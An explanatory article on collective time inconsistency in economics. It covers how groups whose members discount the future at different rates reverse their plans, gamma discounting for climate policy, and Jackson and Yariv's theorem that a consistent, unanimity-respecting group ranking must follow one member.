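# Collective time inconsistency when members discount the future at different rates

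## Discounting, joint decisions and three kinds of consistency

Collective time inconsistency is the tendency of a group to abandon its own plans as time passes, even though no member has changed their mind. It can arise whenever people who discount the future at different rates have to agree on one plan. In 1963 and 1964, the economists Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein identified the underlying difficulty, which is that a society of such people has no obvious single discount rate. The problem affects families that save together, partners who divide profits between payouts and investment, communities that draw down a shared resource, and countries that spend from a sovereign wealth fund. The same mathematics applies to one person with several competing motives.

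Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate collective time inconsistency with a household of two. For each day of delay, Constantine multiplies an outcome's value by 0.5 and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. They enjoy any given outcome equally, and they decide jointly by adding their utilities. The table shows how each of them, and the household, values 10 units of utility on one day and 15 units a day later.

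| | 10 today | 15 tomorrow | 10 tomorrow | 15 in two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Patience | 10 | 12 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Household (sum) | 20 | 19.5 | 13 | 13.35 |

The household takes the 10 units when they are available today, but prefers to wait for the 15 when both rewards are one day further off. Suppose it plans to wait. The next morning only the date has changed, but the 10 units are now available at once. If the household adds up utilities as it did the day before, it gets 20 for taking the 10 units and 19.5 for waiting, so it drops the plan.

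Neither member alone would ever do this. A person with discount factor δ compares 10δᵗ with 15δᵗ⁺¹. The common term δᵗ cancels, so the choice depends only on whether δ is above or below two thirds. Constantine always takes the 10 and Patience always waits, but the amount each has at stake changes with delay. Today Constantine would lose 2.5 by waiting and Patience would gain 2. If both rewards are put off by a day, Constantine's loss halves to 1.25 while Patience's gain shrinks only to 1.6, so the sum favors waiting.

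### The members and the group

A discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which a member multiplies utility for each period of delay. A discount rate expresses the same impatience in percent per year. At rate r, utility t years away counts for e⁻ʳᵗ of its immediate value, so a rate of 5 percent corresponds to a yearly factor of about 0.95. A higher factor, or a lower rate, means more patience. People seem to differ a great deal in how patient they are. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cite Warner and Pleeter, who put individual rates between 0 and 70 percent a year, or yearly factors from 1 down to about 0.5.

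Exponential discounting applies the same factor to every period of delay. If c = (c₀, c₁, c₂, …) is a stream of outcomes, one for each period, its value to such a person is

U(c) = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

where u is the utility of a single period's outcome. A planner, meaning whoever or whatever chooses for the group, needs some way of combining these values into one ranking. The usual way is to multiply each member's utility by a number, the member's welfare weight, and add up the results. Constantine and Patience have equal weights. If Constantine's utility counted three times as much as Patience's, the household would still reverse itself on the same pair of rewards, though only once the 10 units were at least three days away. With a weight of zero for Patience it would never reverse, because its ranking would simply be Constantine's. A ranking like that is dictatorial: it follows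 one member, or members who share the same discount factor, and ignores everyone else.

The household's members have a common stream, meaning that they all live with the same outcomes, as they would if they were choosing a house or a public park. In other problems, the members divide a total at each date and each consumes only a share, so they have private streams. Private streams allow trade. Suppose utility is proportional to consumption and Constantine and Patience start with equal shares every day. If Patience gives Constantine one unit today in return for one and a half tomorrow, Constantine gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and Patience gains 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. They could not make such a trade over a park. The distinction is not sharp, however, because Jackson and Yariv allow the common outcome to be a budget that the members then split, provided that each can predict the utility the split will bring.

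A combined ranking should presumably respect whatever the members agree on. Economists call this the Pareto condition, but they use that name for several different requirements.

- Unanimity of preference: if every member strictly prefers one plan to another, so does the group. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, state the condition in this form. Constantine and Patience would both rather have 10 units today than 11 tomorrow, so their household must too.
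- Unanimity of indifference: if every member is indifferent between two plans, so is the group. Take 13 units tomorrow against a plan with 4 units today and 10 in two days. Constantine values both at 6.5, and Patience values both at 10.4. The household must then be indifferent as well.
- Efficiency of an allocation: no feasible division of the totals would make one member better off without making another worse off. Equal shares fail this test in the trading example.

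Jackson and Yariv work with weak preference. If every member finds one plan at least as good as another, the group must too, and if every member strictly prefers it, so must the group. It follows that the group must be indifferent between two plans whenever every member is. For a common stream, this adds only a slight requirement. If everyone is indifferent between two plans, adding a tiny amount to one makes everyone prefer it, so a group ranking that has no sudden jumps and respects unanimous strict preferences must also respect unanimous indifference.

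Efficiency is a different sort of requirement because it applies to the outcome, not to how the group ranks the alternatives it did not choose. It is still closely linked to welfare weights. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that when members' utility functions are concave (each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before), every efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of the members' lifetime utilities.

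### Consistency, invariance and stationarity

The household's change of plan involves two rankings, today's and tomorrow's. Let V₀(c) be the value a planner puts today on a stream c that starts today, and V₁(c) the value the same planner puts tomorrow on a stream c that starts tomorrow. Let (a, c) stand for outcome a now, followed by the stream c from the next period. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) distinguish the following properties. Each must hold for all outcomes and streams, and the same must be true for every later pair of neighbouring dates.

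- Time consistency: V₀(a, c) ≥ V₀(a, c′) exactly when V₁(c) ≥ V₁(c′). A plan ranked best today is still ranked best when its later steps fall due.
- Time invariance: V₀(c) ≥ V₀(c′) exactly when V₁(c) ≥ V₁(c′). The ranking of futures, measured from the moment of choice, is the same at every date.
- Stationarity: V₀(a, c) ≥ V₀(a, c′) exactly when V₀(c) ≥ V₀(c′). At one moment of choice, delaying two plans by the same period leaves their ranking unchanged.

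Stationarity concerns the ranking held at one moment, while the other two properties compare rankings held at different moments. Three questions about the 10 and the 15 units are enough to tell the three properties apart.

| Who chooses | A. Asked today: 10 today or 15 tomorrow? | B. Asked today: 10 tomorrow or 15 in two days? | C. Asked tomorrow: 10 at once or 15 a day later? | Property satisfied |
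|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience alone | 15 | 15 | 15 | All three |
| The household, adding up afresh each day | 10 | 15 | 10 | Time invariance only |
| The household, keeping to the first day's sums | 10 | 15 | 15 | Time consistency only |
| A person whose discount factor drops overnight from 0.8 to 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 10 | Stationarity only |

Stationarity requires the answers to A and B to agree, time consistency requires B and C to agree, and time invariance requires A and C to agree. Any two of these properties therefore imply the third, so no row could satisfy exactly two. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved this for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal point out that it also holds for whole streams. The argument is the same because the definitions involve only three comparisons (today's ranking of the plans as they stand, today's ranking of the delayed plans, and tomorrow's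 ranking), and each property requires two of them to be equivalent.

The household that adds up afresh each day behaves like the person described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), who always means to save for retirement but, as each chance to save comes up, prefers one more small indulgence. Economists often model such a person with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is exponential except for an extra cut to everything that is not immediate. These preferences are time invariant because the person applies the same formula every day. This leads the person to keep putting off saving, because the extra cut is always measured from the current day.

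The household can avoid the reversal by keeping to its first-day calculation. On the second day it would still multiply Constantine's utility by 0.5 and Patience's by 0.8, as it did when it made the plan. This amounts to letting the welfare weights change over time, so the household's ranking depends on how long ago it started.

It is debatable whether that is a defect. Someone who wants champagne only on New Year's Eve violates both stationarity and time invariance, but the preference is not odd. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point with the example of a drinker whose preferences are not stationary, but whose present and later selves agree about whether wine on day 10 would be better than none. He concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal, unlike stationarity. Stationarity is hard to give up only for someone who wants both time invariance and time consistency.

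### Why the three are easy to confuse

An exponential discounter has all three properties. If stream c is delayed by one period and outcome a comes first, the value is U(a, c) = u(a) + δU(c). When two delayed plans share the same a, u(a) cancels and δ multiplies both remaining terms, so the delayed plans rank in the same order as the original ones, which is stationarity. The person also uses the same U at every date, which is time invariance. Stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency.

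For such a person the differences between these properties have no practical effect, and economists have often used one name for all of them. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) notes that the literature regularly overlooks the distinction between stationarity and time consistency. Jackson and Yariv, for example, call a group's utility function V time consistent if adding the same outcome to the front of two streams never changes their order, and if periods in which two streams coincide don't affect the ranking. The first part of this definition is stationarity. Because V carries no date, the definition also assumes that the group ranks futures in the same way every day. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge in a footnote that other economists call an agent consistent when it does not overturn its plans, and add that the two ideas are similar as long as the agent evaluates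 streams in the same way in each period. They use their definition to prove that only a dictatorial ranking can be time consistent while respecting unanimity. Millner and Heal object that this theorem relies on the group evaluating streams in the same way in each period, which it need not do.

The objection seems logically right, but it does not establish which property a group ought to have. As Millner and Heal concede, the members' own preferences do not establish this either. People who discount exponentially are both consistent and invariant, so their choices do not reveal which property they would keep if a joint decision forced them to give one up.

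The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced stationarity. In a passage that Millner and Heal quote from *Stationary utility and time perspective*, Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson (1964) warned that stationarity does not imply that tomorrow's ranking of the future will match today's. They wrote that their postulates deal with "only one ordering, namely that guiding decisions to be taken in the present".

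### Koopmans's representation

Stationarity is nevertheless a powerful assumption about that one ordering. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked what follows if a ranking of infinite streams satisfies a few simple postulates. Three of them do most of the work:

- The ranking is continuous, so that very small changes in outcomes do not make it jump.
- It is separable, so that trade-offs between some periods do not depend on what happens in the others. A person who enjoys a restaurant meal less after eating out the night before has preferences that are not separable.
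- It is stationary.

A ranking with these properties follows exponential discounting. For some utility function u and a single discount factor δ, one stream ranks above another exactly when it has the higher value of u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + ….

The argument is roughly as follows. Separability and continuity together allow one to write the value of a stream as a sum u₀(c₀) + u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + …, where the function may differ from period to period. Suppose every stream is delayed by one period and the same outcome is put in front of each. The functions u₁, u₂, … now rank the original streams in place of u₀, u₁, …, and by stationarity the ranking must stay the same. Two sums of this kind rank all streams alike only if, apart from added constants, one is a fixed positive multiple δ of the other. Then u₁ is δ times u₀, u₂ is δ times u₁, and so on. An outcome that repeats forever has a finite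 value only if δ is less than 1, so the postulates imply impatience even though none of them mentions it.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, found that Koopmans's original treatment never specified which streams the ranking covers, and that its postulates unintentionally implied bounded utility. Their repaired version requires separability only for the first two periods, because stationarity extends it to the later ones. It also requires that the first period matter at all, that every stream be exactly as good as some constant stream, and that the very distant future have little influence on any comparison.

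In the repaired theorem, a person's ranking of streams determines the discount factor uniquely, but it determines u only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. A welfare weight is therefore meaningful only relative to a choice of units for the members' utilities.

From today's perspective, the household multiplies a unit of utility by 2 if it arrives today, by 1.3 if it arrives tomorrow and by 0.89 if it arrives in two days. The first day of delay reduces the value by 35 percent and the second by about 32 percent. A single discount factor would reduce it by the same percentage each day. The household's ranking is continuous and separable, so the result implies that it is not stationary.

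## Adding up utilities makes the group's discount rate fall with the horizon

The household's shrinking daily discount comes from the arithmetic of averages. Suppose the members share a common stream and all get the same utility u(c) from an outcome c. If member i has discount factor δᵢ and welfare weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of lifetime utilities is

V(c) = D(0)u(c₀) + D(1)u(c₁) + D(2)u(c₂) + …

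with D(t) = w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ + … + wₙδₙᵗ.

The group's discount function, D(t), is the weighted average of its members' discount functions. It gives the value today of a unit of utility t periods away. The ratio D(t + 1)/D(t) shows how heavily the group discounts the period from t to t + 1. For Constantine and Patience with equal weights, the results are as follows.

| Days from now | Household's factor for the next day | Patience's share of the remaining value |
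|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.685 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.774 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.797 | 99% |

Each of these factors is an average of 0.5 and 0.8, weighted by each member's share of the remaining value. A unit of utility five days away is worth 0.03 to Constantine and 0.33 to Patience, so Patience's discount factor mostly determines the household's trade-offs at that distance. The household's factor keeps rising towards 0.8 but never reaches it.

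Jackson and Yariv use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function's values is at most the function's value at the average, to prove a closely related fact. They consider the constant factor that would reduce value by as much over t periods as the group does, which is the t-th root of D(t), and show that it rises with t unless the members' factors are equal. Over one day it is 0.65. Over two days the members' factors are 0.25 and 0.64, which average 0.445, and the square root of that is 0.667. The increase occurs because the square root of an average of squares exceeds the plain average when the numbers differ, and the t-th root likewise gives a larger result for any longer horizon than for a shorter one. This average factor rises more slowly than the one-day factor, reaching only 0.747 over ten days, because it still includes the heavy discounting of the first few days.

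Wei (2016), in *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, shows that in continuous time the collective discount rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the members' rates, with each member again weighted by their share of the remaining value. The collective rate is therefore constant only if all members with a positive weight have the same rate.

### When a weighted sum is present-biased

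Jackson and Yariv's first proposition is that any such weighted sum is present-biased if at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight. By their definition, a present-biased group that is willing to wait for a later reward remains willing when both rewards are put off. In addition, for a wait of any length, there is some pair of rewards for which the group refuses to wait now but would wait if both came later. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) extends the result to members who are not exponential discounters. If the members can be ranked by how fast their impatience declines, the group's impatience declines faster than that of the member whose impatience declines most slowly.

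The proposition depends on its assumption that all members have the same utility function. Suppose the earlier reward is worth 10 to both Constantine and Patience, while the later one is worth 26 to Constantine and 10 to Patience. Waiting a day for the later reward gives the household 13 + 8 = 21, against 20 for taking the earlier one at once, so it waits. If both rewards are a day further off, the later reward gives 6.5 + 6.4 = 12.9 and the earlier one gives 13, so the household chooses the earlier one. This reversal is the opposite of present bias, because here the patient member is the one who doesn't want to wait. Differences in patience still cause the reversal, but they lead to present bias only if members agree on how much better the later reward is.

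Jackson and Yariv's second proposition extends the result from groups that add up utilities to any group that evaluates streams period by period and respects unanimity. Suppose such a group ranks streams by a sum D(0)u(c₀) + D(1)u(c₁) + …, where the D(t) can be any numbers and u can take any value. Then D must be a weighted average of the members' discount functions, up to a choice of unit, so the group is either dictatorial or present-biased.

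The household example shows why there is so little freedom. Since both members are indifferent between 13 units tomorrow and a plan with 4 today and 10 in two days, the household must be too. With D(0) set to 1, this means 13D(1) = 4 + 10D(2). If D(1) is 0.65, D(2) must be 0.445. Both members remain indifferent when the two plans are put off by a day, so D(3) follows from D(1) and D(2) in the same way, and so on for every later date. The household can choose only D(1), anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, which amounts to choosing the welfare weights.

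### Hyperbolic discounting from a spread of exponential discounters

With more members, averages can reproduce discount functions that economists usually associate with individual psychology. Jackson and Yariv take a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of δᵗ over that range is

D(t) = ∫₀¹ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t).

The group's discounting here is hyperbolic. The weights on successive periods are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the one-period discount factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. These factors approach 1 because some members are almost perfectly patient.

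Adding utilities with equal weights favors patient members, because a unit of utility in every period forever is worth 2 to someone with a discount factor of 0.5 and 10 to someone with a factor of 0.9. Multiplying each member's utility by 1 − δ, where δ is that member's discount factor, would make this permanent stream worth the same to everyone. The group's weights on successive periods would then be 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10, …, and its one-period discount factors 1/3, 1/2, 3/5, …. The group is less patient than with equal weights, but its discount factor still rises towards 1.

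An even simpler population produces quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If a fraction λ of the members care only about the present and everyone else has the discount factor δ, then D(t) is (1 − λ)δᵗ for every future period. The extra cut to the weight on the future is λ, the share of members who ignore it.

### From public investment to gamma discounting

Economists first met this problem when they asked how governments should discount the benefits of public projects. Wei traces the averaging of discount functions to Marglin's *The Social Rate of Discount and the Optimal Rate of Investment* (1963) and Feldstein's *The Social Time Preference Discount Rate in Cost Benefit Analysis* (1964). The idea began to influence policy much later, through the economist Martin Weitzman. For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), he asked economists what real (after-inflation) interest rate they would use to discount the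 costs and benefits of projects against climate change. The 2,160 answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent a year, with a mean of just under 4 percent.

Weitzman averaged the discount factors that these answers imply, not the answers themselves. If economist i recommends the rate rᵢ, the rate R(H) for a benefit H years away satisfies

e^(−H·R(H)) = average of e^(−H·rᵢ).

The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a long right tail, which gives the method its name. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) fitted this distribution to the positive answers, and the resulting discount function has a simple formula, about (1 + H/63)^(−2.54). The table compares its rates with those from two imaginary surveys that the paper uses as illustrations, each with two respondents and a mean of 4 percent.

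| Horizon | Answers of 3% and 5% | Answers of 1% and 7% | Weitzman's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 30 years | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 100 years | 3.6% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 400 years | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

A dollar of climate damage a century from now counts for less than 2 cents today at a constant discount rate of 4 percent, and for about 9 cents with Weitzman's method. By 2014 the British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments recommended rates that decline with the horizon.

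Weitzman had argued in 1998 that for the very distant future "the only relevant limiting scenario is the one with the lowest interest rate". Discounting at 7 percent for 400 years leaves practically nothing, so in the survey with answers of 1 and 7 percent, almost all the remaining value comes from the 1 percent answer. This gives extremely low answers great influence. If one of the 2,160 economists recommends −3 percent, that answer alone pushes the average discount factor above 1 after about 256 years, so a benefit at that distance would be worth more than the same benefit today. Fitting a gamma distribution, which has no negative values, avoids this.

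The lowest-rate argument also depends on the respondents being exponential discounters. Anchugina and colleagues consider respondents who discount hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + ht), with different values of h. The group's long-run h is then the harmonic mean of the individual values, not the lowest. If half use h = 1 and half use h = 3, the group's h tends to 1.5. The less patient half's share of the remaining value levels off at about a quarter, because the ratio between the two discount functions settles at three to one.

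### Impatient people and uncertain rates

Weitzman's formula is the same as the household's, but the household's averages the rates at which Constantine and Patience discount utility, which they know. Weitzman presented his method as a way to deal with uncertainty about which rate to use, and *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) again treats the future rate as unknown. In his survey, he also asked about a real interest rate, which applies to money and not to utility. Two equally patient economists may recommend different rates because one expects people to become much richer, so that an extra dollar will add less to their utility.

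Time consistency also depends on whether the average is taken over people or over possibilities. Suppose a person would enjoy a reward equally at any date but knows it might disappear, and thinks its daily chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Today this person values future rewards exactly as the household does, with multipliers of 0.65 for tomorrow and 0.445 for the day after. If the reward still exists tomorrow, its survival is evidence for the higher chance, whose probability rises from 50 to 62 percent. The person's factor for the following day is then 0.685, which equals 0.445/0.65, so the person sticks to today's plan. The household learns nothing overnight about how impatient its members are, and if it gives them equal weights again the next morning, its factor for the following day is 0.65 instead of the planned 0.685.

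Experts' answers to a survey about discount rates could be either ethical judgments or forecasts. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, treat a person's discount rate as an ethical judgment, which others may dislike but can't call incorrect, any more than a preference for whisky over wine. Freeman and Groom point out that Weitzman's question didn't specify which kind of answer he wanted. The words "interest rate" suggest a forecast of market returns, but the mention of climate change may have made respondents think about what people owe to later generations.

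If the answers to Weitzman's survey are ethical judgments, asking more economists measures their disagreement more precisely but does not reduce it. Freeman and Groom consider Weitzman's average defensible in this case, though contentious. If the answers are forecasts of one true rate, their errors partly cancel out. With independent and unbiased forecasts, the rate at horizon H is only σ²H/2n below the mean answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and n their number. For Weitzman's survey, with σ at about 3 percentage points, this is less than a hundredth of a percentage point even at 400 years. Real experts read the same papers, so their errors are correlated. Freeman and Groom therefore also treated the 2,160 answers as carrying only as much information as 12 independent ones. The 400-year rate was still 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under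 gamma discounting. Whether the answers are treated as judgments or forecasts changes the estimated cost of a ton of carbon emissions by a factor of three.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues later surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled*, asking separately about impatience, the effect of growing wealth and the risk-free interest rate. The experts recommended rates between 0 and 10 percent, with a mean of 2.27 percent, and over three-quarters were comfortable with 2 percent. With less disagreement of this kind, an averaged rate would fall more slowly.

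A deeper objection to using the formula for uncertain interest rates is that a planner who maximises the expected sum of discounted utilities would not, in general, arrive at Weitzman's rule, as Gollier (2014) shows in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*. The objection does not affect the household's discount function, which follows from adding up utilities and involves no forecast of interest rates.

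### Weighted discount functions

In *Weighted discounting*, Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020) call any average of exponential discount functions a weighted discount function, whether the average is over members of a group, over rates that one person thinks possible, or both. Most discount functions in common use belong to this class. Wei explains that, by a theorem Sergei Bernstein published in 1928, a smooth discount function is an average of exponential ones exactly when its derivatives alternate in sign, so that it falls, falls ever more slowly, and so on. The hyperbolic function 1/(1 + αt), for example, is the average that results when discount rates follow an exponential distribution with mean α. Jackson and Yariv's evenly spread discount factors give the case α = 1. An observer therefore can't tell from a weighted discount function alone whether it belongs to a divided group or to one present-biased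 person.

Wei also compares groups. Of two groups with the same average rate, the one whose rates are more spread out discounts every future date less heavily. Ebert and colleagues conclude that greater diversity delays investment. Their result is partly a matter of definition, because under Wei's measure one group is more diverse than another exactly when it discounts every date less, so a single person with a rate of 3 percent is more diverse than a single person with a rate of 5 percent. The result is informative about disagreement only when the groups have the same average rate.

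A planner can give extra weight to the less favorable valuations instead of adding all valuations up directly. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a firm that pays dividends to shareholders with different discount rates. In the paper's numerical examples, the planner's caution makes the firm less patient and works against the effect of diversity in discount rates.

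### Fitting one person to a population

Researchers also average across people when they estimate patience. Suppose half of a population discounts like Constantine and half like Patience, and a researcher averages their valuations of a reward worth 100 units of utility. The averages are 65 for a delay of one day and 44.5 for two days. If everyone had a daily discount factor of 0.65, the second figure would be 42.25. A researcher who fits a single quasi-hyperbolic discounter to both averages would infer a daily factor of 0.685 and an extra 5 percent cut to any delayed reward. With discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same procedure gives an extra cut of 25 percent, although nobody in the population is present-biased.

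Jackson and Yariv warn that the mistake is hard to detect from averages, because a population of identical quasi-hyperbolic discounters would produce a similar pattern. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to estimate each person's discounting separately, or at least let discount factors vary across the population.

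## Why a consistent group ranking must follow one member

Reversals can also occur when a household combines preferences without adding up utilities. Suppose it ranks plans by how well they serve the member who gets the least from them, after multiplying each member's utility by 1 − δ to put Constantine and Patience on an equal footing. The household would then wait for 15 units tomorrow instead of taking 10 today, because the lower of the two members' values is 2.4 for waiting and 2 for not waiting. But it would choose 10 units in two days over 15 in three, because the lower values are then 1.25 for the 10 units and 0.94 for the 15. Patience has the lower value when the rewards are near and Constantine has it when they are further off, so the household changes its mind in the opposite direction from when it added utilities.

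Jackson and Yariv proved in 2015 that a well-behaved rule that respects unanimity can avoid such reversals only by following a single member, or members who share a discount factor.

### The premises

Their theorem, the second in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, concerns a common stream and has four premises.

- Each member discounts exponentially, with a factor strictly between 0 and 1, and has a smooth utility function that rises with consumption. Both the factors and the utility functions may differ between members.
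- The group assigns a value to every stream, and this value changes smoothly as the stream changes. (The rule that looks only at the lower value has kinks, so it falls outside the theorem, though it fails anyway.)
- The group respects unanimity of preference.
- The group is "time consistent" in Jackson and Yariv's sense, which combines stationarity with separability.

The fourth premise tacitly includes time invariance, which Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reject as unnecessary.

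These premises imply that the group discounts exponentially, with the same discount factor as some member. If no other member shares that factor, the group also has that member's utility function, so the ranking is dictatorial. Jackson and Yariv point out in *Collective Time Preferences* that this holds even if all members have the same utility function and differ only in patience.

### Why a compromise discount factor fails

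Koopmans's result implies that a continuous ranking with the properties in the fourth premise must use a single discount factor, g. We still need to show that g must equal some member's discount factor.

Suppose that utility equals consumption, and consider a change to a plan that adds x₀ units today, x₁ tomorrow and x₂ the day after, where a negative number means a reduction. To someone with discount factor d, the change is worth

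x₀ + x₁d + x₂d².

Every such change therefore corresponds to a quadratic in d, and anyone whose discount factor makes the quadratic positive welcomes the change. To contradict unanimity, we need a quadratic that is positive at every member's factor and negative at g. The function (d − g)² is zero at g and positive everywhere else, so it is enough to lower it slightly, by some h > 0:

(d − g)² − h = (g² − h) − 2gd + d².

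The polynomial (x − g)² − h equals −h at x = g. It is positive at every member's discount factor if h is less than the squared distance from g to the nearest of those factors. Its coefficients give the change in consumption, which is g² − h today, −2g tomorrow and 1 the day after.

For Constantine and Patience, the obvious compromise discount factor is g = 0.65. The squared distance from g to each member's discount factor is 0.0225, so h = 0.01 is small enough. The change is then +0.4125 today, −1.3 tomorrow and +1 the day after.

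| Discount factor | Value of today's change | Value of tomorrow's change | Value of the change in two days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine, 0.5 | +0.4125 | −0.65 | +0.25 | +0.0125 |
| Patience, 0.8 | +0.4125 | −1.04 | +0.64 | +0.0125 |
| Compromise, 0.65 | +0.4125 | −0.845 | +0.4225 | −0.01 |

Both members want the change, but a household that used the compromise factor would refuse it. Constantine cares little about losing consumption tomorrow and values the extra amount today. Patience cares more about tomorrow's loss but highly values the gain in two days. A household that adds up its members' utilities would accept the change because it multiplies utility two days away by 0.445, while the compromise household multiplies it by only 0.65², or 0.4225. To respect unanimity, the compromise household would have to discount the second day less than the first, and its preferences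 would then no longer be stationary.

The same quadratic works if g lies outside the range of the members' factors, though a simpler change also works in that case. For example, a household with a factor of 0.9 would give up 1 unit today for 1.2 units tomorrow, but neither Constantine nor Patience would.

The assumption that utility equals consumption only simplifies the argument. Jackson and Yariv start from a plan with the same consumption at every date and make very small changes to it. Before discounting, an extra unit then adds the same amount to a given member's utility at each date, so that amount multiplies the whole quadratic and cannot affect its sign.

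The argument does not depend on the number of members either. With h = 0.01, everyone whose factor is below 0.55 or above 0.75 welcomes the change in the table. If someone's factor is 0.64, h must be less than 0.0001, and the group with g = 0.65 violates unanimity only over changes that this person barely cares about. In a large population, almost any value of g will be close to some member's factor, so the theorem hardly limits how patient the group can be. It does rule out a constant discount factor that depends on several members' patience at once but equals no member's own factor.

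### Matching the member's utility function

Now suppose the group uses Constantine's factor, 0.5, but a different utility function. Constantine's utility is proportional to consumption, while the group's is the square root of consumption. To the group, a small extra amount is worth twice as much on a day with 1 unit of consumption as on a day with 4, but to Constantine it is worth the same on both. Constantine would therefore give up a little on the poorer day for one and a half times as much, adjusted for the delay, on the richer day, and the group would refuse.

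Patience may also refuse this exchange, so it does not yet contradict unanimity. But a second change can win Patience over without affecting the disagreement between Constantine and the group. It adds 0.25 units, removes 1 and adds 1 on three other dates with equal consumption, with all three amounts scaled down to be very small. Its value is proportional to (d − 0.5)², where d is the discount factor. This is zero for Constantine and the group, who both have a factor of 0.5, and 0.09 for Patience. If the exchange between the rich and the poor day is much smaller still, Patience and Constantine both gain from the two changes together, but the group rejects them.

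This version of the argument uses five dates, although Jackson and Yariv think three may be enough. It does not rule out pooling the utility functions of members who have the same discount factor, because an average of their utilities still has that factor. If everyone in a society were equally patient, the group could weigh all their tastes and satisfy every premise, so differences in taste alone do not cause the problem.

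### Why short horizons escape

With only two dates, the household could use 0.65 without ever overruling a unanimous preference. The value of a change is then x₀ + x₁d, which is a straight line in d. If the line is positive at 0.5 and at 0.8, it is positive everywhere in between.

For a similar reason, a consistent group ranking of single rewards need not follow one member, provided that the members have the same utility function. Whether someone prefers a smaller reward or a larger, later one depends only on whether their discount factor is above or below a threshold. When Constantine's and Patience's factors are on the same side of the threshold, so is 0.65, which lies between theirs. In the original choice between 10 units and 15 units a day later, the threshold is two thirds, so a household with a factor of 0.65 would always take the 10 units and never reverse its choice.

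The reversal in that example came from adding up utilities. A household that faced only choices of this kind could have avoided it without a dictator. The theorem requires plans that differ at three or more dates, so that some consumption can move earlier while some moves later. Jackson and Yariv note that the conflict disappears if any two available plans differ only by a shift of consumption in one direction.

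### What kind of dictator

In the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, a dictator is a person who gets their way whatever anyone's preferences are. Jackson and Yariv's dictator may be a different person in each society. For example, a society could always use the median discount factor, the one with as many members above it as below. If people's patience changed, a different member would become the median, but the group's ranking would still match one member's at any given time, so it would count as dictatorial. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, calls this ex post dictatorship. Arrow's version is ex ante dictatorship, in which the society names the dictator before it knows what anyone wants.

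The distinction makes the theorem less alarming politically, since no member needs to hold special power. But it does not help someone who wants the decision itself to be a compromise, because once the group uses the median member's discount factor, it ignores how much the others stand to lose.

In the last week of his life, Arrow described to Paul Milgrom a related impossibility theorem about environmental policy, which Milgrom (2024) completed in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*. The theorem concerns a single policy rather than a group's ranking of plans. The policy specifies an action for each state of the environment, regardless of the date. If no two members have the same discount factor and the policy is efficient, it must be some member's favorite.

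Suppose that each day the household can take an action worth 1 to Constantine and nothing to Patience, an action worth 1 to Patience and nothing to Constantine, or a compromise worth 0.6 to each. Choosing the compromise forever is worth 1.2 to Constantine and 3 to Patience. Choosing Constantine's favorite for two days and Patience's favorite forever after is worth 1.5 to Constantine and 3.2 to Patience. Both are better off if the impatient member gets the early days and the patient member gets the rest, but a policy that ignores the date cannot produce this schedule.

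Milgrom's proof begins with the fact that an efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. One period later the same policy is still in force, but from then on it must maximise a sum in which each weight has been multiplied by that member's discount factor. The policy must therefore remain best as the weights shift towards the most patient member who had any weight to begin with, and in the limit only that member counts. Milgrom assumes that every state can follow every other, so the state cannot be used to track the date. Although he defines policies as functions of the state alone, the argument works only if plans that change over time also count as alternatives. Without them, the permanent compromise in the example would be efficient.

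### Private streams and Zuber's theorem

Jackson and Yariv's members all live with the same stream. Stéphane Zuber studied a planner who decides on a separate stream for each member. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, did not assume that the members discount exponentially, or even that they add up utility over time. He asked what their preferences must be like if the planner's ranking is to satisfy three conditions:

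- It respects the Pareto condition.
- It is history independent, so that past consumption has no influence on how the planner ranks futures.
- It is time consistent in the ordinary sense, not in Jackson and Yariv's.

According to Zuber, each member's utility must be a sum over dates, and the planner must rank plans by a linear combination of these utilities. For the ranking to be stationary as well, all members must have the same constant discount rate.

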